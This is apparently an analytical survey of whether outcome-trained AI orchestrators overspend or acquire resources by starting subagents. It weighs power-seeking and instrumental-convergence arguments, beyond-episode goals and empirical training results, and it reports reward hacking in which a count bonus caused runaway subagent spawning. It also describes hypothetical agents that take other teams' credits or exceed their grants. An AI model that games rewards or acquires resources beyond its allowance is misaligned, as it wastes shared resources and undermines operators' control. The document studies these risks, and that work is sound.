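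Thorstad's remaining objection is that the theorems rely on swapping rewards among states, which training does not do. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street and strongly disvalues robbing her. Swapping those values would make robbery the preferred choice, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have turned out that way. The best reply is Krakovna and Kramar's restriction to training-compatible goals, but their assumption that training picks among these goals at random is open to the same objection.

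Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defends convergence more directly. Suppose one position expands, in every direction, the range of probabilities an agent can give to the possible outcomes. An agent that maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent between all outcomes will almost surely choose that position, and will accept some risk to reach it. Tarsney names money, energy and compute as resources that might have this effect. This convergence result therefore covers resources, but only those that help with every possible goal.

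Tarsney also shows where the prediction fails. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the others with a probability of 1/3 each. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that objects to only one outcome should choose the first option, while an agent that values only one should choose the second. Without knowing the goal, we can't say which agent is more likely, so no general ranking by power can settle the choice. An orchestrator that must choose between ten cheap checkers and one expensive expert model may face a similar trade-off.

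### Spending in either direction

If spending follows the reward and the training setup, then across many setups orchestrators should underspend about as often as they overspend, and details of the reward should determine which occurs. Serial collapse, in which an orchestrator stops delegating even though it still can, would then be an ordinary result of training.

Even in single models, training can either reduce or increase tool use. *ToolVision* reports that outcome-only rewards suppress the exploration of tools. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), which also studies image tools, found that models may rarely use them by the end of training, and that a bonus for tool use quickly raised the number of calls with only marginal gains in accuracy. In *ASTRA*, however, turns multiplied under a reward that also had no penalty for calls. The difference may be whether an extra call can raise the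 reward. A model can often answer a question about an image without tools, and a second look adds nothing to the reward for a correct answer, whereas each further subtask solved in *ASTRA* raised the reward. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) identifies a similar incentive in rewards for covering the steps of a reference solution, since each additional call is another chance to match a step.

If this view is right, orchestrators will spawn too few subagents when the subagents are weak, time limits are strict and the starting model usually works alone. They will spawn too many when graders give partial credit, subagents are reliable, time limits are generous and the fine-tuning examples contain a lot of delegation. Changing these conditions should make the same starting model spawn either more or fewer subagents.

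The view can appeal to so many conditions that it can explain almost any result afterwards, so its defenders need to predict before training begins whether spending will rise or fall. The view would be hard to defend if orchestrators with different starting models, harnesses and rewards all kept increasing their spending toward their caps, even on tasks where failed attempts had used as many subagents as successful ones.

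## The view that spending a task allowance is not resource acquisition

The views described so far disagree about why an orchestrator would start a hundred subagents for a job that needs three. Another view is that the reason matters less than it seems, because the orchestrator has wasted resources without acquiring any. The operator granted the allowance, the subagents stop when the task ends, and the next task begins with the same allowance. Similarly, an employee who always books the most expensive flight the travel budget permits is extravagant, but that is poor evidence that they are trying to gain control of the company.

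Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* treats resources as power insofar as they help with every possible goal. An unused allowance partly fits that description, but a subagent looking up charges in Oslo does not. By this standard, an orchestrator that has used its whole allowance has less power than when it started. This is an inference from Tarsney's definition, which was not written with orchestrators in mind. An exception is a run lasting days, in which an orchestrator could keep a large team and give it new briefs as work came up. The team would then serve many goals while the run lasted.

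Thorstad also distinguishes pursuing resources from pursuing them to a degree that would disempower humanity. Most people want a salary, for example, but very few seek world domination. Heavy spending within an allowance shows at most that an orchestrator uses the resources it has been given.

Spending an allowance doesn't show what the orchestrator would do to get more. In an essay on the conditions under which AI systems would seek power, Carlsmith considers an employee who could steal 10 million dollars but has to weigh the money against a roughly even chance of failure, a life on the run and an aversion to lying and stealing. An orchestrator starting a permitted subagent faces none of these drawbacks, so its choice doesn't show how it would weigh them.

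### What the end of an episode changes

Carlsmith argues that a system will seek power only if it cares about outcomes far enough ahead that it has time to gain power and use it. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to break into other computers, even if the extra compute would help. Many useful tasks seem too short to encourage large-scale resource acquisition, though helping a company grow over five years might be long enough. Carlsmith also argues in the earlier *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that short-sighted systems are more likely to give up power once they are done with it.

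Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, turned this idea into a formal design. Their hypothetical agent maximises reward only within the current episode. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and opening the door ends the episode. By the time its actions can affect the outside world, it has already received all its reward, so outside power is useless to it. The argument does not rule out the agent using everything inside the room. If the argument extends to orchestrators, an inference the paper does not make, they should spend heavily within the allowance but not seek resources that outlast the episode.

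Real orchestrators browse the web and edit shared files during a task instead of working in a sealed room, so the outside world can affect their reward. Even a sealed room isn't enough, because the agent might believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, and trick the operator into having someone alter that number later. To address this, Cohen and colleagues make the agent favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. Their proof assumes that the dangerous models need more memory.

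The episode may also end at a different point than developers think. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), in the section *Two concepts of an "episode"*, distinguishes the unit that developers call an episode from the period whose consequences training actually pressures the model to optimize. Suppose that each day an agent can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. If training treats each day separately, the agent should learn to take the point.

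Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran a test of this kind in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Simple learners behaved as expected. But Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, sometimes learned to choose actions that benefited later rounds, in some runs almost 90 per cent of the time. Population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the worst learners with copies of the best, could also produce this behaviour, because it selects learners whose earlier actions have raised their later rewards.

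Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if a behaviour would improve performance, and "revealed" if the training method would teach that behaviour given enough capacity and experience. When an allowance resets after every task, the incentive to save subagents is absent, so an orchestrator's failure to save them isn't evidence about whether it seeks resources. When files or credits carry over to later tasks, the incentive is present, but group-relative training probably doesn't reveal it. If every attempt at a later task starts with something useful that an earlier attempt left behind, the group's mean reward rises, and subtracting that mean from each attempt's reward removes the shared gain. This follows from the formula, but no study seems to have tested it on orchestrators. Developers could reintroduce the incentive by choosing between trained versions by their results over a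 long series of tasks.

### Whether success can satisfy an orchestrator

If an orchestrator's only goal is to succeed at the present task, it has no use for more resources once success is certain. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that some unintended preferences, such as wanting a high score on the current task, may be like this. It compares them to hunger. Almost anyone would lie or steal if that were the only way to eat, but people with enough food don't need to.

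*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, replies that one insatiable preference makes a whole set of preferences insatiable. People don't stockpile oxygen, but someone who needs oxygen and also wants to improve the world can always use more resources. A goal has the same effect if the system is never certain it has achieved it, as with Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. Orchestrators are often in this position because they seldom know for sure that an answer is right.

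However, a preference can be insatiable and still weak. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AI systems to value each additional dollar less than the one before, ideally according to

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$$

where *w* is the system's wealth in dollars and α sets how quickly extra money loses its value. Utility always rises with wealth but never reaches 1. With α = 0.01, the system prefers a 51 per cent chance of 394 dollars to a 50 per cent chance of controlling the universe. It would still accept free resources, so using up an allowance is compatible with very modest ambitions. Small thefts can be too. With a much higher α, the system would rather steal 10 dollars with 99 per cent probability than cooperate for the 51 per cent chance of 394.

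### Five criteria

Testing for instrumental behaviour requires varying the circumstances in which it might appear. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's credits. They varied one condition at a time, including whether the rules permitted the shortcut, whether it was useful and whether the official procedure could succeed. If a model takes a permitted shortcut just as often when the shortcut is useless, usefulness can't explain the behaviour. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that taking a shortcut doesn't by itself confirm instrumental convergence.

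No published source seems to set out criteria for orchestrators. These five are an inference from the arguments above and the design of *Instrumental Choices*:

1. The resources exceed measured need, so blocking them doesn't measurably lower the success rate.
2. The behaviour survives a change of task.
3. The orchestrator keeps resources or saves them for later use.
4. The orchestrator seeks more than the operator granted, or continues after an instruction to stop.
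5. Training did not itself reward the behaviour.

Two criteria, keeping resources and exceeding a grant, distinguish acquiring from spending. The others help rule out simpler explanations, such as a hard task or a habit that training taught directly. Failing a criterion counts against acquisition only if the orchestrator had an opportunity to meet it.

A system that takes another team's credits because it can't finish its task any other way exceeds its allowance, but takes only what the task requires. This is still dangerous, and in *Instrumental Choices*, blocking the official procedure increased shortcuts more than any other change. But it is weaker evidence of a tendency to accumulate resources than taking credits the task doesn't require.

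The criterion about reward is the hardest to apply. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever accompanies success, so a strict reading would exclude almost everything an orchestrator learns, including the behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts. A better test is whether training rewarded the behaviour in the kind of situation where it now appears. If an orchestrator learned on research tasks that subagents help, and later rents servers that no task requires, it has gone beyond what training rewarded.

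*MONA* (2025) proposes training each step on its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which reflects how much the overseer expects the step to help later. An orchestrator trained this way might save resources simply because the overseer approved of saving.

### One log, worked through

Consider an imagined orchestrator trained on an outcome reward. The operator allows 40 subagents per task, and the number resets after each one. One morning's log reads:

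- 9:00. A user asks which of ten cities charge cars to enter the centre. The orchestrator starts ten subagents, one for each city.
- 9:04. All ten return complete reports. The orchestrator starts twenty more with the same briefs.
- 9:08. With ten subagents still available, it asks for sixty more through the official request form. The harness refuses.
- 9:09. It writes a correct answer, and the harness closes every subagent.
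- 9:10. A user asks it to repair a spreadsheet formula. It starts one subagent, which makes the repair.

To measure whether the run needed the twenty duplicates, the operator completes it from 9:04 onward 1,000 times with them and 1,000 times without them. The run succeeds 93.3 per cent of the time with the duplicates and 93.1 per cent without. The standard error of the difference is about 1.1 percentage points, so the duplicates may help slightly but are unlikely to raise the success rate by more than about 2.5 points. Training records show that successful attempts at research tasks used more subagents than failed ones, and that the training harness had no request form.

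| Criterion | Twenty duplicates | Request for sixty more |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds measured need | Yes | Yes |
| Survives a change of task | No | No |
| Kept or saved for later | No opportunity | No opportunity |
| Beyond the grant, or after a stop | No | Weakly |
| Not rewarded in training | No | Yes |

The duplicates look like a wasteful habit from research training. The request for more subagents is more interesting, because training never rewarded it and the orchestrator still had unused ones. But the orchestrator asked through a channel the operator had provided and accepted the refusal. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues treat an official request for more quota as part of the proper procedure, and count submitting a job under someone else's privileged account as the shortcut. A single spreadsheet repair is also weak evidence about other tasks. The operator could learn more by letting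 unused subagents carry over and seeing whether the orchestrator asks again when it has no work for them.

### Why heavy spending might still matter

Defenders of the strong prediction that an orchestrator comes to value resources across tasks can accept that spending differs from acquiring and still regard heavy spending as a warning. Habits learned within an allowance might generalise beyond it, because the same behaviour in training can fit a much broader goal, as with Krakovna and Kramar's training-compatible goals. In an example from Carlsmith, a model trained to collect gold coins for ten minutes could learn to pursue as many coins as possible over all time and earn just as much reward.

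*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* argues that, for AI systems that pursue reward for its own sake, the change from seeking reward in one episode to seeking it across episodes may be small, and that notes passed between instances could cause that change after training. It tentatively estimates a 55 per cent chance that such systems in the near future will care only about reward in the current episode and a 45 per cent chance that they will look beyond it. These are one author's judgments, and most orchestrators may not pursue reward for its own sake.

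Defenders can also say that an orchestrator has few other ways to show a tendency to acquire resources. *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* points out that many people who seem lazy grab resources eagerly in a board game, and that they may hold back elsewhere because they lack options. If an orchestrator can only delegate or finish, an acquisitive one can do little except start more subagents.

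But a merely wasteful orchestrator would do the same. As an invented example, suppose 10 per cent of orchestrators are acquisitive, and that 90 per cent of those overspend, compared with 60 per cent of the rest. Observing overspending then raises the probability that an orchestrator is acquisitive from 10 to only about 14 per cent. Now suppose that 30 per cent of acquisitive orchestrators would take subagents from another account after a refusal, compared with 1 per cent of the rest. Observing that would raise the probability from 10 to about 77 per cent. Overspending can be strong evidence of acquisitiveness only if it is rare among other orchestrators. The hidden habits and rewards described earlier make that doubtful.

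The remaining worry is that a system that never learned to use only what a task needs will use as much as its caps allow when they are raised. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* predicts that training an AI system not to try too hard would change it only superficially, and that the change wouldn't last as the system became far more capable. It argues mainly from a recurring lesson of research on the problem, that planning that simply pushes toward a goal is simpler and more stable than planning that pushes a little but not too much. It adds that even a lazy agent might build a harder-working servant to do its job. Starting subagents is a mild version of this, though the prediction concerns superintelligence. An operator can test whether an orchestrator uses more just because it is allowed to by raising the cap from 40 to 4,000 on tasks that need ten subagents. An orchestrator that then starts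 4,000 still hasn't acquired anything under the five criteria, but 3,990 of its subagents are occupying hardware that other users may need.

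## Whether orchestrators overspend when resources carry no price

The weak prediction is that an orchestrator trained only to succeed will spend up to its cap as long as more spending helps. Testing this requires a training run with no cost term in the reward and a record of what the orchestrator used. Three projects come close to such a test, and their results differ. Agents trained with Recursive Agent Optimization took roughly two to twenty-three times as many steps as single agents on tasks that both solved. Wu and colleagues found that critical steps hardly changed while accuracy rose under their method, LEAD-RL, but increased under simpler ways of dividing credit among the agents. In ParaVT, which answers questions about long videos, calls to subagents fell to zero within seven training steps.

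### Agents that start copies of themselves

In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained language models to delegate to copies of themselves. The agent writes Python code and can call a function that starts a subagent with its own goal. Subagents can start further subagents, so a run forms a tree with the user's task at the root. Training updates the shared model on the actions of every agent in the tree.

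Each agent in the tree gets its own reward:

$$R(X) = s(X) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|C(X)|}\sum_{c \in C(X)} s(c)$$

Here *s(X)*, between 0 and 1, is the agent's success on its own task *X*, *C(X)* is the set of subagents it started, and λ is the weight of a bonus for their success rate. An agent that starts no subagents gets no bonus. On two of the three benchmarks λ was zero, so starting a subagent neither added to the reward nor reduced it. The training signal is this reward minus the average root reward of the other attempts at the same task.

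The TextCraft-Synth benchmark is a crafting game with invented recipes, where the agent may have to craft an item's ingredients first. Easy tasks have two or three levels of crafting, medium tasks four to six and hard tasks seven to nine, and the agents trained only on medium ones. DeepDive consists of questions that take a chain of web searches to answer, such as the release year of a film about a legend linked to the last ruler of an unnamed state. Oolong-Real consists of questions about Dungeons & Dragons transcripts of 55,000 tokens or more, and λ was 0.4 on this benchmark.

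For comparison, Gandhi and colleagues trained the same base models as single agents that could not delegate. In the table, steps and tokens are averages over the tasks that both agents solved or, for Oolong-Real, the tasks on which both scored above zero. The crafting figures come from the runs with the larger context limit.

| Benchmark | Score, single | Score, recursive | Steps, single | Steps, recursive | Tokens, single | Tokens, recursive |
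|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting, easy | 97% | 100% | 11 | 21 | 25,000 | 34,000 |
| Crafting, medium | 87% | 98% | 60 | 109 | 775,000 | 181,000 |
| Crafting, hard | 20% | 88% | 252 | 694 | 8,619,000 | 1,225,000 |
| DeepDive | 24% | 40% | 5.2 | 121.2 | 19,900 | 561,400 |
| Oolong-Real | 0.203 | 0.320 | 7.1 | 61.5 | 15,100 | 324,800 |

The recursive agent took more steps in every setting, but on medium and hard crafting it used far fewer tokens. A single agent rereads its whole history at every step, so its token count grows roughly with the square of the run's length, while subagents start with short histories. Providers usually charge much less for text a model has just read, which narrows the difference in cost. If a reread token costs a tenth as much as a new one and a written token costs five times as much as a new one, the recursive agent is about 40 per cent more expensive than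 the single agent on easy crafting and about 35 per cent cheaper on hard crafting.

### Whether the extra steps were wasted

The gap on DeepDive is weak evidence of gross overspending. Gandhi and colleagues evaluated 50 questions and the single agent solved 24 per cent of them, so the two agents have at most 12 solved questions in common. With 12 questions, one run of 1,000 steps would add 83 steps to the average.

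These 12 questions are also an unusual sample, because a search of about five steps happened to be enough to answer them, and the recursive agent could not have known this in advance. Judging the recursive agent by the single agent's step count is close to judging it by the shortest successful run, which understates what a reliable method requires. The recursive agent solved 20 of the 50 questions, including at least eight that the single agent did not solve. If the token averages held for all 50 questions, each additional correct answer would have taken about 3.4 million tokens. A user might well refuse to spend that many, but a reward that doesn't penalize token use always favors the additional answer.

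Gandhi and colleagues did not train a recursive agent with a tighter step limit for comparison. An agent limited to 30 steps might also have solved 20 questions, which would mean three quarters of the work was wasted, or it might have solved only 13. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) shows how much such a control can matter. It found that on randomly drawn programming tasks, subagents brought a small gain at several times the cost. For one model, adding a single sentence that told a lone agent to probe the reference program moved its score toward that of the whole team, so some of the subagents' apparent contribution was available from one agent with a slightly longer prompt.

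The recursive agent in the DeepDive setup was instructed to "make effective use of subagents", so some of its delegation was obedience. But the language model that judged the subagents' work was instructed to fail a subtask, even one with a correct answer, if the subagent had delegated wastefully, for instance by passing on nearly its whole goal. The reward therefore penalized some kinds of waste, and the agent still averaged 121 steps.

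The easy crafting tasks provide better evidence. Both agents solve nearly all of them, so selection hardly distorts the comparison, and a program checks the results exactly. The recursive agent took 21 steps, compared with 11 for the single agent, and its success rate was three percentage points higher. Most of the ten extra steps were probably unnecessary.

The training setup may explain the delegation on easy tasks. Gandhi and colleagues limited every agent in the tree to 25 steps and trained only on medium tasks, where the single agent needed 60 steps on average. A recursive agent that did not delegate would often have run out of steps. The prompt also described delegating intermediate ingredients as "highly recommended". The agent may have learned to delegate under these conditions and continued to do so on easy tasks, which would fit the view that spending follows the training setup.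 No one has tested this explanation by training with a looser step limit.

Successful runs on crafting tasks and Oolong-Real also usually stayed below the depth limit, whereas one would expect them to reach it if success alone drove agents toward their caps. On crafting tasks, depth rose with difficulty but reached at most about ten of the twelve levels allowed. On Oolong-Real, nearly all successful runs used one level of subagents where two were available. On DeepDive, the average depth was 2.9 on questions that both agents solved and 4 on those that only the recursive agent solved. Gandhi and colleagues interpret this as more effort on harder questions, but the result is more ambiguous because 4 was also the limit, and the agent might have gone deeper if allowed.

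Gandhi and colleagues checked whether a single agent could do as well by spending the same effort on repeated attempts. They let it try each crafting task up to 25 times and counted a success if any attempt worked. It solved 48 per cent of the hard tasks, against 88 per cent for one run of the recursive agent, and took more than twice as many steps overall. On Oolong-Real, the best of 25 single-agent attempts scored 0.291 with 197 steps, while the recursive agent scored 0.320 with about 60. So delegation worked better than repetition on these two benchmarks. They did not run this check on DeepDive, where the gap in steps was widest.

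On Oolong-Real, the reward also ruled out the single agent's learned method of searching the transcript for matching words, which is quick but often wrong. The judge of the subagents' work had instructions to fail any answer found that way and to accept only answers that came from reading the text. As a result, the recursive agent used about 2.6 tokens per token of transcript, whether the transcript had 55,000 tokens or 175,000. This is about what one would expect from an agent that reads everything once and passes the results upward.

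The published token comparison covers three benchmarks but omits the fourth, finding a single email in an inbox, which would have been the most informative. On that task, the recursive agent learned faster at first, but the single agent caught up, so delegation had no visible benefit by the end of training. The number of subagents the recursive agent still started at that point would have been close to a direct measure of waste.

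*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) retrained Recursive Agent Optimization as a baseline with three random seeds and confirmed that it beats single agents, by 40 percentage points on crafting and 13 on a cooking game with shared tools. The paper doesn't report subagent counts, but its log of automatic checks allows a rough estimate. On crafting, a variant that checked only whole tasks needed about 20,000 checks over the training run, while Recursive Agent Optimization, which also checks every subtask, needed about 551,000. That suggests about 26 subagents per attempt on crafting, and the same reasoning gives about six on the cooking game, where agents interfere with one another. The same training method led to very different team sizes in the two environments, but these estimates come from totals for whole training runs, so they don't show whether the teams were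 growing.

### A bonus that made subagent numbers run away

In one experiment, a small change to the bonus produced clear overspending. Gandhi and colleagues compared two versions of the bonus on the crafting game, with λ at 0.4. One version rewarded the success rate of an agent's subagents, as in the formula above, and the other rewarded the number that succeeded.

An agent that completes its task with two successful subagents earns 1.4 under the rate bonus and 1.8 under the count bonus. With twenty successful subagents, it still earns 1.4 under the rate bonus but earns 9 under the count bonus. The count bonus can even outweigh the reward for completing the task, because an agent that fails the task but has three successful subagents earns 1.2, more than the 1 it would get for solving the task without subagents.

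With the count bonus, the agent learned to start many subagents on easy, unnecessary subtasks. The number of subagents and the time per training step kept climbing, and the success rate dropped sharply after step 40 of 50. With the rate bonus, training stayed stable. The runaway spawning is reward hacking and provides little evidence about instrumental convergence, since the bonus rewarded spawning directly. But it shows that a small language model can learn mass spawning within a few dozen training steps when spawning is rewarded. If models of this size don't show similar behaviour elsewhere, it is therefore unlikely to be because they cannot learn it.

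The rate bonus also favors delegation. An agent that solves its task alone gets a reward of 1, while one that solves it and hands a trivial errand to a single subagent gets 1.4. Delegating more doesn't increase the bonus. The Oolong-Real runs used this bonus, so only the crafting and DeepDive runs had no reward for using subagents.

### The same team reward with three ways of sharing credit

Wu and colleagues compared three ways of training on the same outcome reward, which differ in which agents learn from it and how. In main-only training, only the orchestrator learns, and the subagents stay fixed. In joint training with shared credit, every agent receives the advantage of the whole attempt. LEAD-RL also trains everyone, but a language model first labels each subagent's report as helpful, neutral or harmful, and the label decides which advantages the subagent can receive:

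$$g(c, A) = \begin{cases} \max(A, 0) & \text{if the report is helpful} \\ A & \text{if it is neutral} \\ \min(A, 0) & \text{if it is harmful} \end{cases}$$

*A* is the advantage of the whole attempt. Suppose one of four attempts succeeds. Its advantage is about 1.7, and each failed attempt's is about −0.6. Under shared credit, a misleading report in the successful attempt gets 1.7, and a useful report in a failed attempt gets −0.6. LEAD-RL gives both reports zero. It then divides the subagents' advantages by their number, so a large team doesn't get extra weight in training. The orchestrator still receives the ordinary advantage for its decisions to delegate.

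On a fixed set of validation questions, accuracy under LEAD-RL rose by 6.78 percentage points while critical steps stayed roughly constant. Critical steps grew substantially under both main-only training and shared credit, and accuracy improved little under shared credit. The ordering was the same on the training questions. After 30 updates, an attempt took about 296 critical steps with main-only training, 226 with shared credit and 132 with LEAD-RL, although shared credit and LEAD-RL answered the same proportion of questions correctly, about 55 per cent.

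When the reward did not penalize resource use, that use grew in two variants but not, at first, in the third, LEAD-RL. The growth under shared credit is some of the clearest evidence of overspending in any of these runs, because another policy trained on the same questions matched its accuracy with 41 per cent fewer critical steps. After about 50 updates, LEAD-RL's critical steps also began to climb faster, with no lasting gain in correctness. The run ended after 60 updates, so it is unclear whether the climb would have continued. Wu and colleagues recommend that developers watch efficiency during training rather than simply keep the last checkpoint.

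Critical steps don't measure how many subagents ran, however. Wu and colleagues allowed up to 16 per attempt but don't report how many were used. Multiplying the average speedup by the average critical steps gives a rough estimate of total work, which the table shows for BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches. The base model is Ling-3-Flash before any of this training. The fine-tuned model had been trained on examples, and all three reinforcement learning variants started from it.

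| Model | Accuracy | Critical steps | Estimated total work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 58.0% | 251 | 424 |
| After fine-tuning on examples | 72.5% | 403 | 545 |
| Main-only training | 70.4% | 422 | 599 |
| Joint training, shared credit | 71.0% | 323 | 449 |
| LEAD-RL | 73.5% | 244 | 418 |

The largest increase in resource use came from fine-tuning on examples, before any reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning raised critical steps by 61 per cent and accounted for nearly all the gain in accuracy. LEAD-RL then brought total work back to about the level of the base model. Token use also ended near the base model's level, at 336,900 per question compared with 330,700. Training examples can evidently teach an orchestrator to use more resources, and reinforcement learning can reverse this even when the reward doesn't account for resource use.

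Main-only training is the closest of the three to a direct test, because only the orchestrator learned and it learned only from success. After training, the system did about 10 per cent more total work than the fine-tuned model it started from, and its accuracy was two points lower. This is consistent with overspending, but the orchestrator can also search the web itself, so the extra steps may not come from using more subagents.

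With shared credit, critical steps grew during training, yet the final model used fewer on BrowseComp than the starting model. Wu and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. They chose the final checkpoints by validation results, so this one may come from early in the run. The training questions may also have been easier than BrowseComp's.

The subagents that LEAD-RL kept using were useful as a group, since accuracy fell from 73.5 to 66.5 per cent when the trained model had to work without them. It is less clear how many were useful individually. The judge labelled 32 per cent of their reports helpful, 10 per cent harmful and 58 per cent neutral. The neutral label covers duplicated work and unsupported guesses, but also careful searches that found nothing and anything the judge was unsure about. A search that finds nothing can still rule out a possibility, so a neutral report isn't necessarily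 wasted.

One published run shows this kind of restraint. The task was to find the number of extras in a cricket match described only through clues such as an unusual dismissal and three run-outs. The orchestrator narrowed the possibilities to five matches and started five subagents, one for each, although it could have started sixteen. Four returned reasons to reject their match. Wu and colleagues picked the example to illustrate good delegation, so it can't show how common such restraint is.

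They attribute LEAD-RL's efficiency to reliable reports that spare the orchestrator from searching again, but they did not measure this. If they are right, some of the spending under the other two variants was a sensible response to bad subagents rather than overspending, and removing it would have lowered the success rate.

### How calls fell to zero in ParaVT

In *ParaVT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about long videos. The main agent first sees up to 64 frames spread evenly over the video. It can then make several tool calls at once, each requesting a closer look at one stretch. During reinforcement learning, each call starts a subagent, a fresh copy of the model that sees only that stretch and returns a short summary.

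Yang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 97,000 examples, 30 per cent of which contained such calls. The fine-tuned model averaged 2.5 calls per attempt. They then applied standard group-relative training with a reward for correct answers and well-formed output. By step 7 the average had dropped to zero, and it stayed there.

They give two reasons. First, the overview frames were enough for many questions, so attempts without calls succeeded about as often as attempts with them, and the reward didn't consistently favour calling. Second, training requires some randomness in the model's word choice to produce varied attempts, and under that randomness the model often wrote calls in a different notation from the one it had been taught or left sections unclosed. The software can't execute a malformed call, so no subagent starts and the attempt provides no evidence that a closer look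 would have helped. The formatting problem grew worse during training, with the share of attempts containing a properly marked answer falling from 30 to 20 per cent by step 9.

The reward did not penalize the use of subagents, but it included points for format. An attempt that writes several calls has more chances to make a format error than one that answers directly, so skipping subagents was probably the safer choice under these conditions.

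Yang and colleagues tested the first reason by randomly varying the number of overview frames from 4 to 64, so that some questions became hard to answer without a closer look. This change alone raised the average number of subagent calls over the training run from 0.02 to 1.36. So the same model, with the same starting habits, called subagents far more often when they could affect the answer. The additional calls didn't improve the results, and on one benchmark the score fell from 67.5 to 65.3. The complete method, which also stabilizes the format and adds a small reward for well-formed calls, averaged 0.21 calls. Without that reward, the average fell to 0.04.

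In two other runs the model made no calls at all. One started from a version that had been fine-tuned on additional examples of parallel calls and had scored better before reinforcement learning. The other used the older Qwen2.5-VL, whose output was nearly always well formed over 520 training steps. The lack of calls reflects a failure to explore rather than restraint, because a model that never tries a subagent can't learn how useful one is.

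The zero in the training curve may overstate how completely the model with standard training gave up calls, because it describes attempts sampled with randomness during training. The model trained with the complete method averaged only 0.21 calls under those conditions. In the final evaluation, where the model always picked its most likely next word and each call returned video frames directly instead of a subagent's summary, the complete method's model made calls on nearly every question and issued several at once on 94 per cent of them. Yang and colleagues don't report how often the model with standard training made calls in that evaluation.

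ParaVT counts against the broad claim that training on success pushes spending upward by default. It doesn't refute the weak prediction, which applies only where more spending raises the success rate and the orchestrator has discovered that it does. The standard training may also have led to too few calls. The complete method scored 60.4 per cent on LongVideoBench against 57.5, with gains of about one point or less on the other benchmarks. But it changed the format as well as the calls, and Yang and colleagues trained each version only once.

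### Less complete evidence from other systems

In *WideSeek-R1*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to fill in large tables from web searches, with a reward based mainly on whether the answer was right. Its orchestrator can only start subagents, up to ten at a time for up to ten rounds. They describe a "common failure mode" in which the orchestrator keeps starting subagents without improving the answer. This is a direct report of overspending under an almost pure outcome reward, but they don't say how often it happened.

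Their explanation is that if every agent's words count equally in training, an attempt with twenty agents has ten times the influence of an attempt with two, so training reinforces whatever the large teams did when they succeeded much more strongly. Xu and colleagues therefore average over the agents in each attempt. Wu and colleagues and Gandhi and colleagues make similar corrections, which suggests that all three groups thought large teams could harm training. Because of these corrections, their results may understate the effect of an uncorrected outcome reward.

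Using the whole allowance isn't always wasteful in this system. When Xu and colleagues varied the number of parallel subagents, the trained model's score kept rising up to the limit of ten, where it reached 40 per cent. The untrained model's score had begun to decline by then, probably because the model couldn't sort out conflicting reports. Training had made the tenth subagent useful, so an observer who saw only the number of useful subagents rise might mistake the model's improved ability to use resources for a stronger tendency to acquire them.

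Models whose training is unknown also show some restraint when the number of subagents has no set limit. In one mode of the benchmark *Gaia2* (2026), the main agent can start as many subagents as it likes until time runs out. The average number was fairly similar across model families, and the most successful models started more. That pattern fits useful delegation better than starting as many subagents as possible, although the time limit discourages very large teams.

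This section excludes two other systems because their rewards include penalties related to team size. *The Era of Agentic Organization* (2025) applies a fixed penalty when an orchestrator tries to start more workers than its pool contains. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) penalizes a team that hires fewer agents than its budget allows, so team growth in that system isn't evidence of what a reward for success alone would have encouraged.

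### Which way spending moved

None of these experiments blocked subagents to check whether success fell, which would be the strict test of overspending. The closest evidence comes from two comparisons, and both suggest moderate waste. On easy crafting tasks, almost twice the steps added three points. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, the policy trained with shared credit used far more critical steps than another policy with the same accuracy. Except in the experiment that rewarded the number of subagents, no run shows an orchestrator filling its allowance with useless subagents. Whether spending rose or fell depended on how the developers divided credit, what the model had learned from examples and whether a subagent could affect the answer.

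This evidence favours the view that spending follows the reward and the training setup, but it isn't decisive because the models were small or mid-sized and most of the caps were low. A limit of 16 subagents leaves little room for the behaviour the weak prediction describes, especially if several of the 16 are useful. The table separates changes during training from comparisons with a single agent because only changes during training show an orchestrator learning to spend more or less.

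| System | Reward | Resource counted | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues, crafting | Success of each agent | Steps, compared with a single agent | Higher: 21 against 11 on easy tasks, 694 against 252 on hard ones |
| Gandhi and colleagues, DeepDive | Judged success, with some wasteful delegation failed | Steps, compared with a single agent | Higher: 121.2 against 5.2 |
| Gandhi and colleagues, count bonus | Success plus payment per successful subagent | Subagents during training | Rose without limit |
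| Wu and colleagues, main-only | Correct final answer | Critical steps during training | Rose |
| Wu and colleagues, shared credit | Correct final answer | Critical steps during training | Rose, with little gain in accuracy |
| Wu and colleagues, LEAD-RL | Correct final answer, with credit filtered by report quality | Critical steps during training | Flat on validation questions; rose late on training questions |
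| Yang and colleagues, standard training | Correct answer and format | Subagent calls during training | Fell from 2.5 to 0 |
| Yang and colleagues, older model | Correct answer and format | Subagent calls during training | Zero throughout |
| Xu and colleagues | Mainly a correct answer | Repeated spawning, described without counts | Rose in some runs, before a correction |

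## What happens when training pays for spawning subagents

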